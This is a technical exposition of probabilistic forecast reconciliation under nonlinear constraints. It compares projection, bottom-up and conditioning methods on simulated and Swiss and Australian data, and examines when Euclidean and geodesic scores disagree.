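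Girolimetto and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using forecasts that must add up across both regions and time periods. Besides the Australian national accounts, they forecast the number of nights Australians spent away from home, using 525 monthly series for regions, states and purposes of travel. They also forecast totals over 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 months. They used 85 test periods with 1,000 scenarios each, and divided all scores by those of a base forecast that reused past errors.

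The CRPS and the energy score disagreed about which projection was best. These are the results for samples from a normal distribution:

| Forecast | Relative CRPS | Relative energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reconciliation | 0.973 | 0.951 |
| Projection labeled oct(bdshr) | 0.951 | 0.891 |
| Projection labeled oct_h(bshr) | 1.019 | 0.860 |

The two projections estimate the covariance of the forecast errors differently. One, oct_h(bshr), estimates it for the most detailed series and derives the rest by adding up. Compared with the same samples before reconciliation, it made the CRPS about 5% worse and the energy score about 10% better. For yearly totals alone, it improved the energy score by 22%.

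The reverse also happened with samples built from past errors, where oct(bdshr) improved the relative CRPS to 0.975 but raised the relative energy score to 1.047. The scores probably disagree because they weight the series differently. In the geometric mean of CRPS ratios, business travel to one small region counts as much as all travel in Australia, whereas the large totals dominate the energy score. For either projection, an evaluator who saw only the relative CRPS would reach the opposite conclusion about whether to use it from one who saw only the relative energy score.

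In the national accounts, which have 95 quarterly series, the methods that ignored correlations between errors did best. Two of them had a significantly better CRPS than the base forecasts for quarters, half-years and years, with the greatest gains for yearly totals. Weights based on estimated correlations helped less. Girolimetto and colleagues had 91 test periods, but the covariance matrix of the errors had more than 200,000 distinct entries.

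### Three ways to reconcile under nonlinear constraints

Biswas and colleagues were the first to reconcile forecast distributions under nonlinear constraints. They divide the series into free ones and constrained ones, which the free series determine. In the Swiss immigration data, the free series are the 52 cantonal counts of immigrants and foreign residents. These counts determine the other 29 series: the cantonal rates, the two national counts and the national rate.

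**Bottom-up** uses only the base forecasts of the free series. The forecaster draws scenarios for them and calculates the other series from those scenarios. The results are always coherent, but the method discards any information in the direct forecasts of rates and national totals.

**Projection** moves each simulated scenario to its nearest coherent point. Biswas and colleagues try three ways to measure "nearest":

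- Unweighted projection uses ordinary Euclidean distance.
- Variance-weighted projection divides each squared difference by the variance of that series' past forecast errors, so unreliable forecasts move more.
- Full projection also takes account of correlations between the errors. The estimate shrinks the correlations toward zero, because there are too few past errors to measure them all precisely.

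On a curved surface there is no formula for the nearest point, so the computer searches for it separately for each scenario. Some incoherent points have no nearest coherent point. For example, if a rate is x/y and y can be any number except zero, coherent points come arbitrarily close to a point with x = 0, y = 0 and a nonzero rate, but never reach it. The revised version of the paper solves this by keeping denominators above a small positive number. Other points have several nearest coherent points, but a continuous base forecast gives such points a total probability of zero.

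**Conditioning** restricts the base distribution to coherent points. Biswas and colleagues approximate this with a method from engineering, the unscented Kalman filter, which treats the direct forecast of a rate as a noisy measurement of the ratio of the counts. Suppose the base forecasts for a canton are 10 thousand immigrants, a foreign population of 50 thousand and a rate of 0.25, with typical errors of 1 thousand, 2 thousand and 0.02. The calculation has four steps:

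1. Choose a few pairs of counts that represent the forecast distribution of the two counts. The method needs 2n + 1 points for n free series, so 5 here and 105 for the Swiss data.
2. Calculate the rate for each pair. The results have a mean of about 0.200 and a standard deviation of about 0.022.
3. Combine this indirect estimate with the direct forecast of 0.25. The two are about equally reliable, so the reconciled rate is about 0.227.
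4. Adjust the counts according to how strongly each one varies with the rate. Immigrants rise to about 11.2 thousand and the foreign population falls to about 49.1 thousand.

The direct forecast of the rate also reduces the uncertainty, lowering the standard deviation for immigrants from 1 thousand to about 0.73 thousand. The forecaster then draws pairs of counts from a normal distribution with the new means and covariances and calculates the rate for each pair.

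Variance-weighted projection would move the central forecast to nearly the same place. Full projection and conditioning give identical distributions when the constraints are linear, the base forecast is normal and both methods use the same covariance matrix. Differences between them in these experiments therefore come from the curvature of the constraints, the normal approximation and the estimates of the error covariances.

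Conditioning is much faster than full projection because it adjusts one distribution instead of searching separately for each scenario. For one year of the Swiss immigration data and 1,000 scenarios, Biswas and colleagues report 0.063 seconds for conditioning and 5.19 seconds for full projection. But conditioning assumes that the free series are normally distributed, which rules out series with many zeros or small whole numbers.

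### Results on simulated surfaces

Biswas and colleagues simulated two free series, B₁ and B₂, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A third series, U, depends on them in one of three ways:

- paraboloid: U = B₁² + B₂²
- saddle: U = B₁² − B₂²
- ripples: U = sin B₁ + cos B₂

They generated 1,000 time steps, trained a separate random forest (an average of many decision trees) for each series on the first 80%, and tested on the rest. They simulated the base forecasts by drawing past errors for all three series from the same time step, which preserves the dependence between the series' errors.

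In the revised version of the paper, conditioning has a relative CRPS of 0.94, 0.96 and 0.94 on the three surfaces, and a relative energy score of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. The two scores agree here, probably because the three series have similar scales. In the first version, the values were 0.96, 0.95 and 0.91 for the CRPS and 0.94, 0.94 and 0.89 for the energy score. The scores changed by up to 0.03 between versions, which is as large as most of the gaps between conditioning and projection. In the first version, the projections had relative CRPS values between 0.93 and 0.98, while bottom-up was slightly worse than the base at 1.01 to 1.02. These results are good evidence that reconciliation helped in this setting, but weak evidence that conditioning is better than projection.

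These surfaces are also nearly flat at the scale of the forecast errors. The free series have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so they stay close to zero, where the sine curve is almost straight. On the paraboloid, an error of 0.1 in one free series moves the point only 0.01 from the tangent plane. The simulation therefore gives little evidence about forecast errors large enough to span a strongly curved region.

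#### More free series

An appendix to the revised version repeats the simulation with 10, 20 and 50 free series. These are the results for conditioning, with those for two free series for comparison:

| Free series | CRPS: paraboloid | CRPS: saddle | CRPS: ripples | Energy: paraboloid | Energy: saddle | Energy: ripples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
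| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Gains of 4% to 8% shrink to 2% or less, and on the paraboloid the base forecast is better than conditioning with 20 or 50 free series. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the representative points of the unscented Kalman filter become unstable as the number of free series grows. This can't fully explain the smaller gains, because projection doesn't use these points and its gains shrink too. With 50 free series, the best projection on each surface has a relative CRPS between 0.99 and 1.00.

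Another likely reason is that reconciliation has less information to use. If one equation links all the series, reconciliation can correct the errors in only one direction. If the constraint is also flat and all errors are independent and equally large, unweighted projection removes 1/(n + 1) of the total squared error for n free series, which is a third when n = 2 and about 2% when n = 50. The gains are larger for the Swiss data, which have 81 series but also 29 constraints, so a large number of series is not a problem in itself.

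The model confidence set, the group of methods that the test cannot rule out as the best, includes conditioning in all of these larger simulations except the paraboloid with 50 free series, where the base forecast scores better. Because the ratios are so close to 1, being in the set is only weak evidence in favor of conditioning.

### Results on Swiss and Australian data

The Swiss data cover 1981 to 2024. Besides immigration, Biswas and colleagues forecast the number of foreign residents who acquire Swiss citizenship and the corresponding rate. For each series they fitted a standard time-series model (ARIMA) to 12 years of data and forecast the next year.

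The Australian data contain quarterly tourist numbers for eight states from 1998 to 2017, the national total, and each state's share of that total. The shares make the constraints nonlinear. The evaluation covers 40 quarterly forecasts.

The table gives each method's relative CRPS, with the base forecast at 1:

| Method | Swiss immigration | Swiss citizenship | Australian tourism |
|---|---|---|---|
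| Bottom-up | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Unweighted projection | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| Variance-weighted projection | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Full projection | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Conditioning | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Unweighted projection is worse than the base on all three datasets, by as much as 36%. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to the different scales of the series. As a linear example, suppose the national forecast is 100,000 immigrants and the 26 cantonal forecasts add up to 97,400. The nearest coherent point in Euclidean distance spreads the gap of 2,600 equally over all 27 numbers, so the national forecast falls by 96 people and every canton's forecast rises by 96. This change is negligible for the country but amounts to 12% for a canton with a forecast of 800 immigrants.

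Variance weighting avoids this. If the typical error is 2,000 people for the national forecast, 40 for the smallest canton's and 300 for each of the others, it lowers the national forecast by about 1,660 people and raises the smallest canton's by less than one.

Conditioning has the lowest relative CRPS on all three datasets, but its lead over full projection is small on the Swiss data, at 0.02 and 0.01. With only thirty yearly forecasts, these gaps could easily change in a different test period. On the tourism data the lead is larger, and conditioning is the only method that beats the base forecast. But the base forecast is also in the model confidence set, so the 3% gain over it could be due to chance.

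A user who needs coherent forecasts cannot use the base forecast, so bottom-up, the simplest coherent method, is a more useful comparison. Dividing the ratios for conditioning by those for bottom-up gives about 0.96 for both Swiss datasets and 0.94 for tourism. By this measure, using the direct forecasts of the constrained series helps most on the tourism data, even though every other reconciliation method scored worse than the base forecast there.

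#### Why there is no energy score for the real data

Biswas and colleagues leave out the energy score here because the series with the largest values would dominate it. The choice of score can change the conclusion, as it did in the Australian tourism study by Girolimetto and colleagues, where its two scores disagreed about the same projections.

The relative CRPS avoids this problem but does not measure dependence between series. Full projection and conditioning both use estimated correlations, so the real-data results test only part of what these methods do. Biswas and colleagues could have divided each series by its typical past error before calculating the energy score, but that would not have addressed their separate warning that scores based on Euclidean distance can mislead on a curved surface.

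## Why moving a forecast onto a curved surface can raise its Euclidean error

Projection replaces an incoherent forecast with the nearest coherent point. If the constraints are linear, this never increases the Euclidean error of a point forecast, whatever the outcome. With nonlinear constraints, projection can increase the error, and on some surfaces it does so more often than not.

### The right angle on a flat surface

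Suppose the forecasts for two cantons and their total, in thousands of immigrants, are 10, 20 and 33. The nearest coherent point is (11, 21, 32). The line from the base forecast to this point is perpendicular to the plane of coherent points, and the outcome lies in that plane. The base forecast, the reconciled forecast and the outcome therefore form a right triangle, in which the base forecast's error is the longest side. By Pythagoras' theorem,

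base's squared error = (distance moved)² + reconciled forecast's squared error

If the outcome is (12, 22, 34), the squared error is 9 for the base forecast and 6 for the reconciled forecast, and the squared distance between the two forecasts is 3. Girolimetto and colleagues credit this guarantee to a 2021 paper by Panagiotelis and co-authors.

The guarantee covers the sum of squared errors over all series, so the error for a single series can still rise. In the example, the error for the total rises from 1 thousand to 2 thousand. If the forecaster weights the series before projecting, the guarantee applies to the weighted distance.

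### Where the argument fails

On a curved surface, the line from the base forecast to the nearest coherent point is still perpendicular to the surface at that point, so it is perpendicular to the tangent plane there, the flat plane that just touches the surface. But the outcome can now lie off that plane. Let D be the distance that projection moves the forecast, and let h be the outcome's distance from the tangent plane, positive if it is on the same side as the base forecast and negative otherwise. Then

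base's squared error − reconciled forecast's squared error = D² − 2Dh

On a flat surface h is zero, and the gain is always D². If the surface bends toward the base forecast, h is positive, and projection increases the error if h exceeds D/2.

Suppose two quantities x and y must satisfy y = x², and the outcomes (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are equally likely. The separate point forecasts with the lowest expected squared error are the means, 0 for x and 1 for y. Together they give the point (0, 1), which is incoherent because 0² is not 1.

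The squared distance from (0, 1) to a coherent point (x, x²) is x² + (x² − 1)², which is smallest at x² = ½. The nearest coherent points are therefore (0.707, 0.5) and (−0.707, 0.5). The table compares these forecasts with the bottom-up forecast, which keeps the forecast of x and squares it to get y, and with the true distribution.

| Forecast | Coherent | Mean squared error | Expected energy score |
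|---|---|---|---|
| Separate means, (0, 1) | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nearest coherent point, (0.707, 0.5) | Yes | 1.75 | 1.18 |
| Bottom-up, (0, 0) | Yes | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, 1), each with a 50% chance | Yes | 1.00 (for its mean) | 0.50 |

Projection raises the mean squared error by 75%. If the outcome is (1, 1), the squared error falls from 1 to 0.34, but if it is (−1, 1), the squared error rises from 1 to 3.16. Projection also makes the forecast of y, which was exact for both outcomes, wrong by 0.5.

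No other single coherent point would do better. The mean squared error of any point forecast equals that of the true mean plus the squared distance from the forecast to the true mean. Every coherent point is at least 0.866 from the true mean, (0, 1), so its mean squared error is at least 0.75 higher. The increase therefore comes from requiring one coherent point to represent the whole distribution.

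The two-point distribution is coherent, and its energy score is half that of the base point and less than half that of the projected point. A forecaster could have reached it by projecting scenarios instead of means. Separate forecast distributions would make x equal to 1 or −1 with 50% probability each, and y equal to 1 with certainty. Every scenario drawn from them is already coherent, so projection would leave it unchanged.

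Variance weighting, which helped on the Swiss data, makes the point forecast worse here. Because the forecast of y has no error, weighting adjusts only x and moves the forecast to (1, 1) or (−1, 1), which gives a mean squared error of 2.00.

### Choosing one coherent forecast

When coherence requires y = x², the mean of coherent scenarios is usually incoherent, as it was for the unemployment rate. The mean of y exceeds the square of the mean of x by the variance of x, so the two are equal only if x is certain.

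Biswas and colleagues suggest the Fréchet mean as a possible alternative. It is the coherent point with the smallest average squared distance to the distribution, using a distance the forecaster chooses. With Euclidean distance, it is the coherent point nearest to the ordinary mean, so here it is (0.707, 0.5) or its mirror image.

With geodesic distance, measured along the parabola, the Fréchet mean is (0, 0), halfway between the two outcomes. The path from there to either outcome is 1.48 long, so the mean squared path length is 2.19, compared with 3.00 for (0.707, 0.5). Mean squared Euclidean distance ranks the points the other way, with 2.00 for (0, 0) and 1.75 for (0.707, 0.5). Neither point describes the future well, since y is certain to be 1 but is 0 at the first point and 0.5 at the second. On most surfaces the Fréchet mean also has no formula, so a computer has to search for it.

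### When projection must help

Projection onto a curved surface can still be guaranteed to reduce the error, depending on which side of the surface the base forecast is on. In the parabola example, a base forecast of (0, −1) is below the curve, and its nearest coherent point is (0, 0), where the tangent is horizontal. The whole parabola lies on or above this tangent and the base forecast is below it, so h is never positive. For an outcome of (1, 1), projection lowers the squared error from 5 to 2.

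Nespoli, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Reconciliation*, prove this kind of result for surfaces that bend in only one direction, such as a bowl. The documentation of their software, SUPSI's *jnlr.should*, gives the test as a formula. (SUPSI is a Swiss university of applied sciences.) If f is the constraint function, which is zero on the surface, projection must reduce the error if

λ × f(base forecast) > 0

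The sign of f shows which side of the surface the base forecast is on. λ is the smallest eigenvalue of f's matrix of second derivatives at the reconciled point, restricted to directions along the surface, and its sign shows which way the surface bends. For the parabola f = x² − y, the base forecast (0, −1) gives f = 1 and λ = 2, so the product is positive. The base forecast (0, 1) gives f = −1 and λ = 0.67, so the product is negative and there is no guarantee.

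This guarantee never helps a forecaster who predicts every mean perfectly. The average of points on the edge of a bowl-shaped region lies inside the region, where the guarantee doesn't hold. Moving a forecast away from the true mean always raises its expected squared error. The theorem therefore applies only to forecasts that miss the true mean by falling outside the region.

It also doesn't cover rates, because the surface for a ratio such as immigrants divided by foreign population is saddle-shaped, bending up in one direction and down in another.

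#### Several constraints

Girolimetto and colleagues prove a similar result for one convex constraint function, meaning one that curves upward or is flat in every direction. They extend it to several constraints, stating that projection always helps if every constraint function is convex and positive at the base forecast.

This condition is not quite enough to stop projection from raising the error. Suppose three quantities u, v and w must satisfy w = 0 and u² + v + 2w = 0. The left-hand sides are both convex functions, and both are positive at the base forecast (0, −0.2, 0.5). Projection moves this forecast to (0, 0, 0). If the outcome is (1, −1, 0), the squared error rises from 1.89 to 2.00.

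The correction combines one step for each constraint, and the proof works only if each step goes from the positive side of its constraint toward zero. In this example, the step for the second constraint goes the other way because correcting for the first constraint overshoots the second. A forecaster can check this from the signs of the Lagrange multipliers, which give the size and direction of each step.

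#### A ball around the reconciled forecast

For surfaces of any shape, Girolimetto and colleagues find a region of outcomes for which projection helps:

1. Take the plane halfway between the base forecast and the reconciled forecast. Outcomes on the reconciled forecast's side of this plane are closer to the reconciled forecast.
2. Find the coherent point on this plane that is nearest to the reconciled forecast, and call its distance r.
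3. Projection reduces the error for every outcome less than r from the reconciled forecast.

When projection moves (0, 1) to (0.707, 0.5), r is about 0.99. The outcome (1, 1) is 0.58 from the projected point, inside the ball, and projection lowers the Euclidean error. The outcome (−1, 1) is 1.78 from the projected point, outside the ball, and projection raises the error.

The proof uses a path along the surface from the reconciled forecast to the outcome, and this path must stay inside the ball. On a steep parabola, there may be no such path. For example, projection moves a base forecast of (1, 100) to about (9.98, 99.55), and r is about 100. The ball includes the outcome (−10, 100) on the other arm of the parabola, but projection raises the error for that outcome from 11 to 20.

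For small errors, the ball's radius is roughly √(D / curvature). With a curvature of 1, a forecast 0.01 away from the surface gives a ball of radius about 0.1. The region of guaranteed improvement is therefore smallest when the forecast is nearly coherent and the surface is strongly curved.

### How often projection helped in simulations

Nespoli and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated surfaces. Two free series followed the same kind of random process as in Biswas and colleagues' experiments, and a third depended on those two. The researchers generated 10,000 points, trained a machine learning model on 10% of them, used 40% to estimate its errors and tested it on the remaining half. The table shows how often projection brought the point forecast closer to the outcome, and how often the theorem guaranteed this in advance. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 at the lowest level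 and 0.7 at the highest.

| Surface | Helped, lowest noise | Guaranteed, lowest noise | Helped, highest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 87% | 46% | 55% |
| Absolute value | 59% | 13% | 59% |
| Mixed quadratic | 37% | 15% | 38% |
| Paraboloid | 34% | 10% | 33% |
| Quartic | 34% | 11% | 29% |

The error never rose in a case where the theorem guaranteed an improvement. This must hold if the theorem is correct, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. The theorem's practical value depends on how many cases it covers, and on the paraboloid it covered fewer than a third of those in which projection helped.

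With two constraints at once, projection helped in 28% to 48% of cases, and the corresponding theorem guaranteed an improvement in only 1% to 10%. Again, projection helped in every case where the theorem guaranteed an improvement.

The low figure for the paraboloid is close to what perfect forecasts of the means would give. Suppose the outcome lies on the bowl z = x² + y², where x and y are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The mean of z is then 0.02, so the best separate forecasts of the coordinates give the point (0, 0, 0.02), which projection moves down to (0, 0, 0). This reduces the error only if the outcome's z is less than 0.01, which has a probability of about 39%.

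But in this example, projection raises the mean squared error by only 2%, from 0.0204 to 0.0208. The gains and losses from projection can differ greatly in size, so the share of cases in which it helps is a poor guide to its effect on the average error.

Girolimetto and colleagues got much higher success rates in their own simulations. For the curve y₁ = y₂⁴, they simulated 1,000 base forecasts for each of many true values. When they shifted the forecasts by 0.3 toward the side where projection is guaranteed to help, it helped almost every time. With no shift, or a small one toward the other side, it helped less often where the curve bent more strongly. They put the success rate at roughly 80% to 90% even in the worst cases.

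Another simulation used a rate equal to 100 times one count divided by another, with counts of about 100 and 300. Projection helped in more than 85% of cases under most conditions. It helped less often, but still in more than 79% of cases, when forecasts had little or no bias away from the surface and a large bias along a strongly curved direction.

The two sets of simulations probably differ because the researchers made the base forecasts differently. Girolimetto and colleagues added random errors to every coordinate of the true values. In the ratio simulation, the error in the rate had a standard deviation of about 10, compared with a true rate of about 33, so the base forecasts were often far from the surface and projection had a large error to remove. Nespoli and colleagues trained a model to predict the next point, and such a model tends to forecast the means.

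### Estimating the chance of improvement

Nespoli and colleagues also have a result for saddles and other surfaces that bend in more than one direction. An earlier draft, *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, described it as a probabilistic guarantee. The abstract of the 2026 journal version calls it an error reduction theorem, but SUPSI still documents it as an estimate of the probability that projection will reduce the error. A guarantee for every forecast is impossible, because the parabola is a counterexample.

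The estimate uses the same halfway plane as the ball theorem. The forecaster projects the point forecast and each scenario of the sample forecast onto the surface, then counts the projected scenarios that are closer to the reconciled point than to the base point. If 140 of 200 are, the estimated probability that the outcome will be closer to the reconciled point is 70%. The method treats the projected sample as the true distribution, so a poor sample forecast gives a poor estimate.

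A high probability of improvement does not ensure a lower average error. In the parabola example, projection helps for one outcome and hurts for the other, so the estimated probability is exactly 50%. But projection lowers the squared error by 0.66 in the first case and raises it by 2.16 in the second.

Nespoli and colleagues ran 25 simulated studies for each surface and checked how often the estimate's whole confidence interval was on the correct side of 50%. On the paraboloid, this happened 73% of the time at the lowest noise and 67% at the highest. On the Rastrigin surface, which has many bumps, the share fell from 56% to 6%. They attribute such declines to worse forecast distributions at higher noise.

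They also tried projecting a forecast only if its estimated probability of improvement exceeded a threshold. On the exponential surface, projecting every forecast was close to the best possible strategy. On the Rastrigin surface, projecting every forecast increased the error, and a threshold of 0.6 gave only a slight improvement over never projecting. On the other seven surfaces with one constraint, thresholds of about 0.5 to 0.6 worked best. Only users who can accept some incoherent forecasts can use this option.

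These results all concern point forecasts. Biswas and colleagues describe a comparable guarantee for whole forecast distributions under nonlinear constraints as an important open problem.

### Results for death rates and unemployment

Girolimetto and colleagues also projected point forecasts of real data on annual deaths, populations and death rates for American men, and on monthly employment and unemployment in Australia. They measured accuracy with a geometric mean of ratios, as in the relative CRPS, but used root mean squared error instead of the CRPS. The table covers all series, and the base forecast has a value of 1.

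| Data and forecast horizon | Bottom-up | Unweighted projection | Variance-weighted projection | Full projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1 year | 0.795 | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| US deaths, 10 years | 1.003 | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.962 |
| Australian unemployment, 1 month | – | 1.026 | 0.978 | 0.968 |
| Australian unemployment, 24 months | – | 1.092 | 0.982 | 1.013 |

There is no bottom-up forecast for unemployment because the series form two overlapping hierarchies.

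Most of the large gain for US deaths at one year came from replacing the direct forecasts of the death rates with forecast deaths divided by forecast population. Bottom-up makes the same replacement, and projection improved on it by only about 2% at one year and about 4% at ten years.

For unemployment, unweighted projection was worse than the base forecasts at both horizons, and full projection was worse at 24 months. Girolimetto and colleagues write that both methods still outperformed the base forecasts at the longest horizon, but this is inconsistent with their own figures.

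Curvature may not be the cause of these losses. Unweighted projection can make many small series worse, as it did on the Swiss data, and the geometric mean can then rise even when the total squared error falls. To isolate the effect of curvature, an evaluator would need to measure error before and after projection using the same distance that the projection minimizes.

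## When Euclidean scores and distances along the surface disagree

The energy score measures error in a straight line, even when all possible outcomes lie on a curved surface. The true distribution still gets the best expected score, but the ranking of two wrong forecasts can reverse if an evaluator measures distance along the surface instead.

### Why the true distribution still wins

The earlier proof of strict propriety covers every distribution with a finite mean, including one that puts all its probability on a curved surface. So no other forecast, coherent or not, can match the true distribution's expected score.

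The finite-mean condition can fail when one quantity is a ratio. If a forecaster draws the foreign population from a normal distribution and divides immigrants by it, the rate has no finite mean, because the normal distribution allows populations arbitrarily close to zero. The problem is purely theoretical for a population of 50 thousand with a standard deviation of 2 thousand, since zero is 25 standard deviations away. But when the denominator is small and uncertain, a few simulated rates can be enormous and dominate the score. Keeping denominators above a small positive number solves this, as does an exponent β below 1.

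Strict propriety doesn't determine the order of the wrong forecasts, however, and that order can depend on how the evaluator measures distance.

### A road around a lake

Suppose a road follows the shore of a circular lake with a radius of 1 kilometer. It runs counterclockwise from the easternmost point, at 0 degrees, to 300 degrees, where a cliff blocks the remaining 60 degrees. The two ends are 1 kilometer apart in a straight line but 5.24 kilometers apart by road.

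Snow will block the road at 0 or 10 degrees, with equal chance. Forecaster A gives 270 and 300 degrees a 50% chance each, and forecaster B gives 75 and 105 degrees a 50% chance each. These are the distances in kilometers from each forecast position to each possible outcome:

| Forecast position | Straight line to 0° | Straight line to 10° | By road to 0° | By road to 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 270° | 1.414 | 1.532 | 4.712 | 4.538 |
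| A: 300° | 1.000 | 1.147 | 5.236 | 5.061 |
| B: 75° | 1.218 | 1.075 | 1.309 | 1.134 |
| B: 105° | 1.587 | 1.475 | 1.833 | 1.658 |

Each forecaster's two positions are 30 degrees apart, so the spread term, half the average distance between two draws, is 0.129 in a straight line and 0.131 by road. A's expected Euclidean score is 1.273 − 0.129 = 1.144. Its expected road score, from the same formula with road distances, is 4.887 − 0.131 = 4.756.

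| Forecast | Expected Euclidean score | Expected road score |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (0° or 10°) | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| A (270° or 300°) | 1.144 | 4.756 |
| B (75° or 105°) | 1.209 | 1.353 |

The true distribution scores much better than both forecasts under either distance, but A scores better than B with Euclidean distance and worse with road distance. With B as the base forecast, A's relative score is 0.95 with Euclidean distance and 3.5 with road distance. An evaluator would therefore report that A is 5% better than the base or three and a half times as bad, depending on the distance used.

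Both scores are strictly proper. Road distance is the difference between two positions on a single line, so the road score is the CRPS of the position along the road.

The cliff causes the reversal. If a bridge crossed the missing 60 degrees, A's positions would be only 60 to 100 degrees from the outcomes by the shorter route. A's road score would fall to 1.265 and B's would stay at 1.353, so A would win under both scores. The bridge would not change the Euclidean scores, because they depend only on where the points are.

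#### Forecasts that are almost right

Strict propriety doesn't guarantee that rankings become reliable as forecasts approach the truth. Suppose both forecasters improve, so that each now gives 90% of the probability to the true distribution and the remaining 10% to the two wrong positions.

The excess score is quadratic in the difference between the forecast and true probabilities. That difference is now a tenth as large, so the excess is a hundredth as large for both forecasters and both distances. The expected Euclidean scores become 0.0546 for A and 0.0552 for B, and the road scores become 0.0908 and 0.0567. The two distances still rank the forecasters in opposite orders, although both forecasts are close to the truth. Whether the rankings agree depends on how far the misplaced probability is from the outcome, not on how much of it there is.

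The choice of distance also affects training. In the revised version of their paper, Biswas and colleagues suggest replacing projection with a neural network that learns to reconcile forecasts by minimizing a proper score such as the energy score. With enough data, a network that could represent the true distribution would learn it under either distance. A less flexible network can produce only imperfect forecasts, and the distance determines which one it learns. If it could produce only A or B, it would learn A from the Euclidean score and B from the road score.

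### The snowfall example

The example of the road around the lake adds scores to an example by Nespoli and colleagues. In theirs, heavy snow is forecast around a large lake, and the forecast gives a probability distribution over where the snow will disrupt traffic. An official can send road maintenance crews in advance to one place on the road network so that they can respond quickly.

Their drawing shows a disruption and two candidate sites for the crews. One site is closer to the disruption in a straight line but much farther by road. Sending the crews there would cost far more, but a Euclidean measure of error ranks it as the better choice.

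The example shows that straight-line distance and driving distance can rank two points differently. It contains no numbers and doesn't score any forecast distributions, so it doesn't show that the energy score would rank two forecasts in the wrong order. The candidate sites are also more like decisions than forecasts. An official with the true distribution could choose the site with the lowest expected driving distance, whichever score had led to that distribution. The choice of score matters when the official must choose among imperfect forecasts.

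In the lake example, we can work out how the forecast affects the crew's drive. Suppose the crew waits halfway between the two positions in the forecast it receives, which minimizes the expected drive if the forecast is right.

| Forecast used | Waiting position | Average drive (km) | Average flight (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5° | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A | 285° | 4.89 | 1.28 |
| B | 90° | 1.48 | 1.35 |

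A crew with a truck drives more than three times as far with A's forecast as with B's, so the road score ranks the forecasts correctly for that crew. A crew with a helicopter would fly slightly less far with A's forecast, so the Euclidean ranking is correct for that crew, even though every possible outcome lies on the road.

The choice of distance therefore depends on more than the shape of the constraint surface. Geodesic distance is appropriate if an error matters because someone or something then has to move along the surface. That is true of road crews, and it may be true of some physical systems. Biswas and colleagues mention power grids, water networks and chemical reactors as systems with nonlinear constraints. An operator who planned for one state of a reactor and finds it in another may have to steer it through states that obey the same balance equations.

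In immigration forecasting, nothing travels from the forecast to the outcome along the surface of coherent points. If an official plans for 10 thousand immigrants and a foreign population of 50 thousand, and the actual numbers are 12 and 52 thousand, the result is a shortage of beds and school places. Neither the straight-line nor the geodesic distance measures this shortage directly, and a quantile loss for each count would be a closer measure.

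### When the two distances agree

Straight-line distance is an accurate approximation to geodesic distance if the points are very close together, according to *Geodesic Distance Estimation with Spherelets* (2019). Otherwise the two can differ dramatically, unless the surface has very low curvature and is close to flat overall. The lake road shows how quickly the gap grows:

| Angle between two points | By road (km) | Straight line (km) | Straight line is shorter by |
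|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.1% |
| 30° | 0.524 | 0.518 | 1.1% |
| 60° | 1.047 | 1.000 | 4.5% |
| 90° | 1.571 | 1.414 | 10% |
| 180° | 3.142 | 2.000 | 36% |
| 300° | 5.236 | 1.000 | 81% |

For a path of length s on a circle of radius R, the straight line between its endpoints is shorter by a fraction of about s²/(24R²) if s is small compared with R. Halving s therefore reduces this fraction to a quarter. This is why the true distribution, with outcomes only 10 degrees apart, gets 0.044 under both scores.

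For Euclidean distance to reliably approximate distance along the surface, the path along the surface must be short, not just the straight line between the points. On the curve y = x², the points (−10, 100) and (10, 100) are 20 apart in a straight line but about 202 apart along the curve. If the outcome is (−10, 100), a forecast of (10, 100) has a smaller Euclidean error than a forecast of (−8.5, 72.25), which is 27.8 away in a straight line. Along the curve, the second forecast is less than one-seventh as far from the outcome as the first.

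On an arc of less than half a circle, straight-line distance always grows with road distance, so both give the same answer about which of two points is closer to an outcome. But they can rank average errors differently. Suppose the road has a radius of 1 kilometer and two forecasters each forecast a single position on each of two days. The first misses by 80 degrees on both days, while the second is exact on the first day and misses by 170 degrees on the second. The average road error is 1.40 kilometers for the first forecaster and 1.48 for the second, but the average straight-line errors are 1.29 and 1.00 kilometers, so the second forecaster scores better. Straight-line distance shortens large errors proportionally more than small ones, which favors a forecaster who makes occasional large misses.

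#### A margin that makes the ranking safe

An evaluator can check whether curvature could change a ranking. Suppose the straight-line distance between any two of the scenarios and outcomes is shorter than the distance along the surface by at most a fraction ε. Let D be the average distance along the surface from a forecast's scenarios to the outcome.

Switching from straight-line to surface distance raises the first term of the score by at most εD. It also raises the spread term, which the score subtracts, by at most εD, because two draws from the forecast cannot be farther apart than the sum of their distances to the outcome, and so half their average distance is at most D. The score therefore changes by at most εD in either direction.

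Two forecasts rank the same under both distances if their Euclidean scores differ by more than ε(D₁ + D₂). For example, if ε is 1% and both forecasts are on average 2 units from the outcome, a difference of more than 0.04 guarantees the same ranking. If the scores are about 1, a method that is 5% better stays ahead, but one that is 2% better might not. This bound is a worst case, since the changes to the two terms of the score partly cancel. It applies only to coherent forecasts, because an incoherent point is not on the surface and has no distance along it.

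#### Ratios and simulated surfaces

The surfaces in the published reconciliation studies are mostly too flat for the two distances to differ much. In the earlier comparison of two immigration-rate scenarios, they differed by less than one part in a million with the rate as a fraction. Even if the evaluator divides immigrants, foreign population and rate by typical errors of 1 thousand, 2 thousand and 0.02, the distance along the surface between two coherent points near (10, 50, 0.20) that are five typical errors apart is less than 1% longer than the Euclidean distance.

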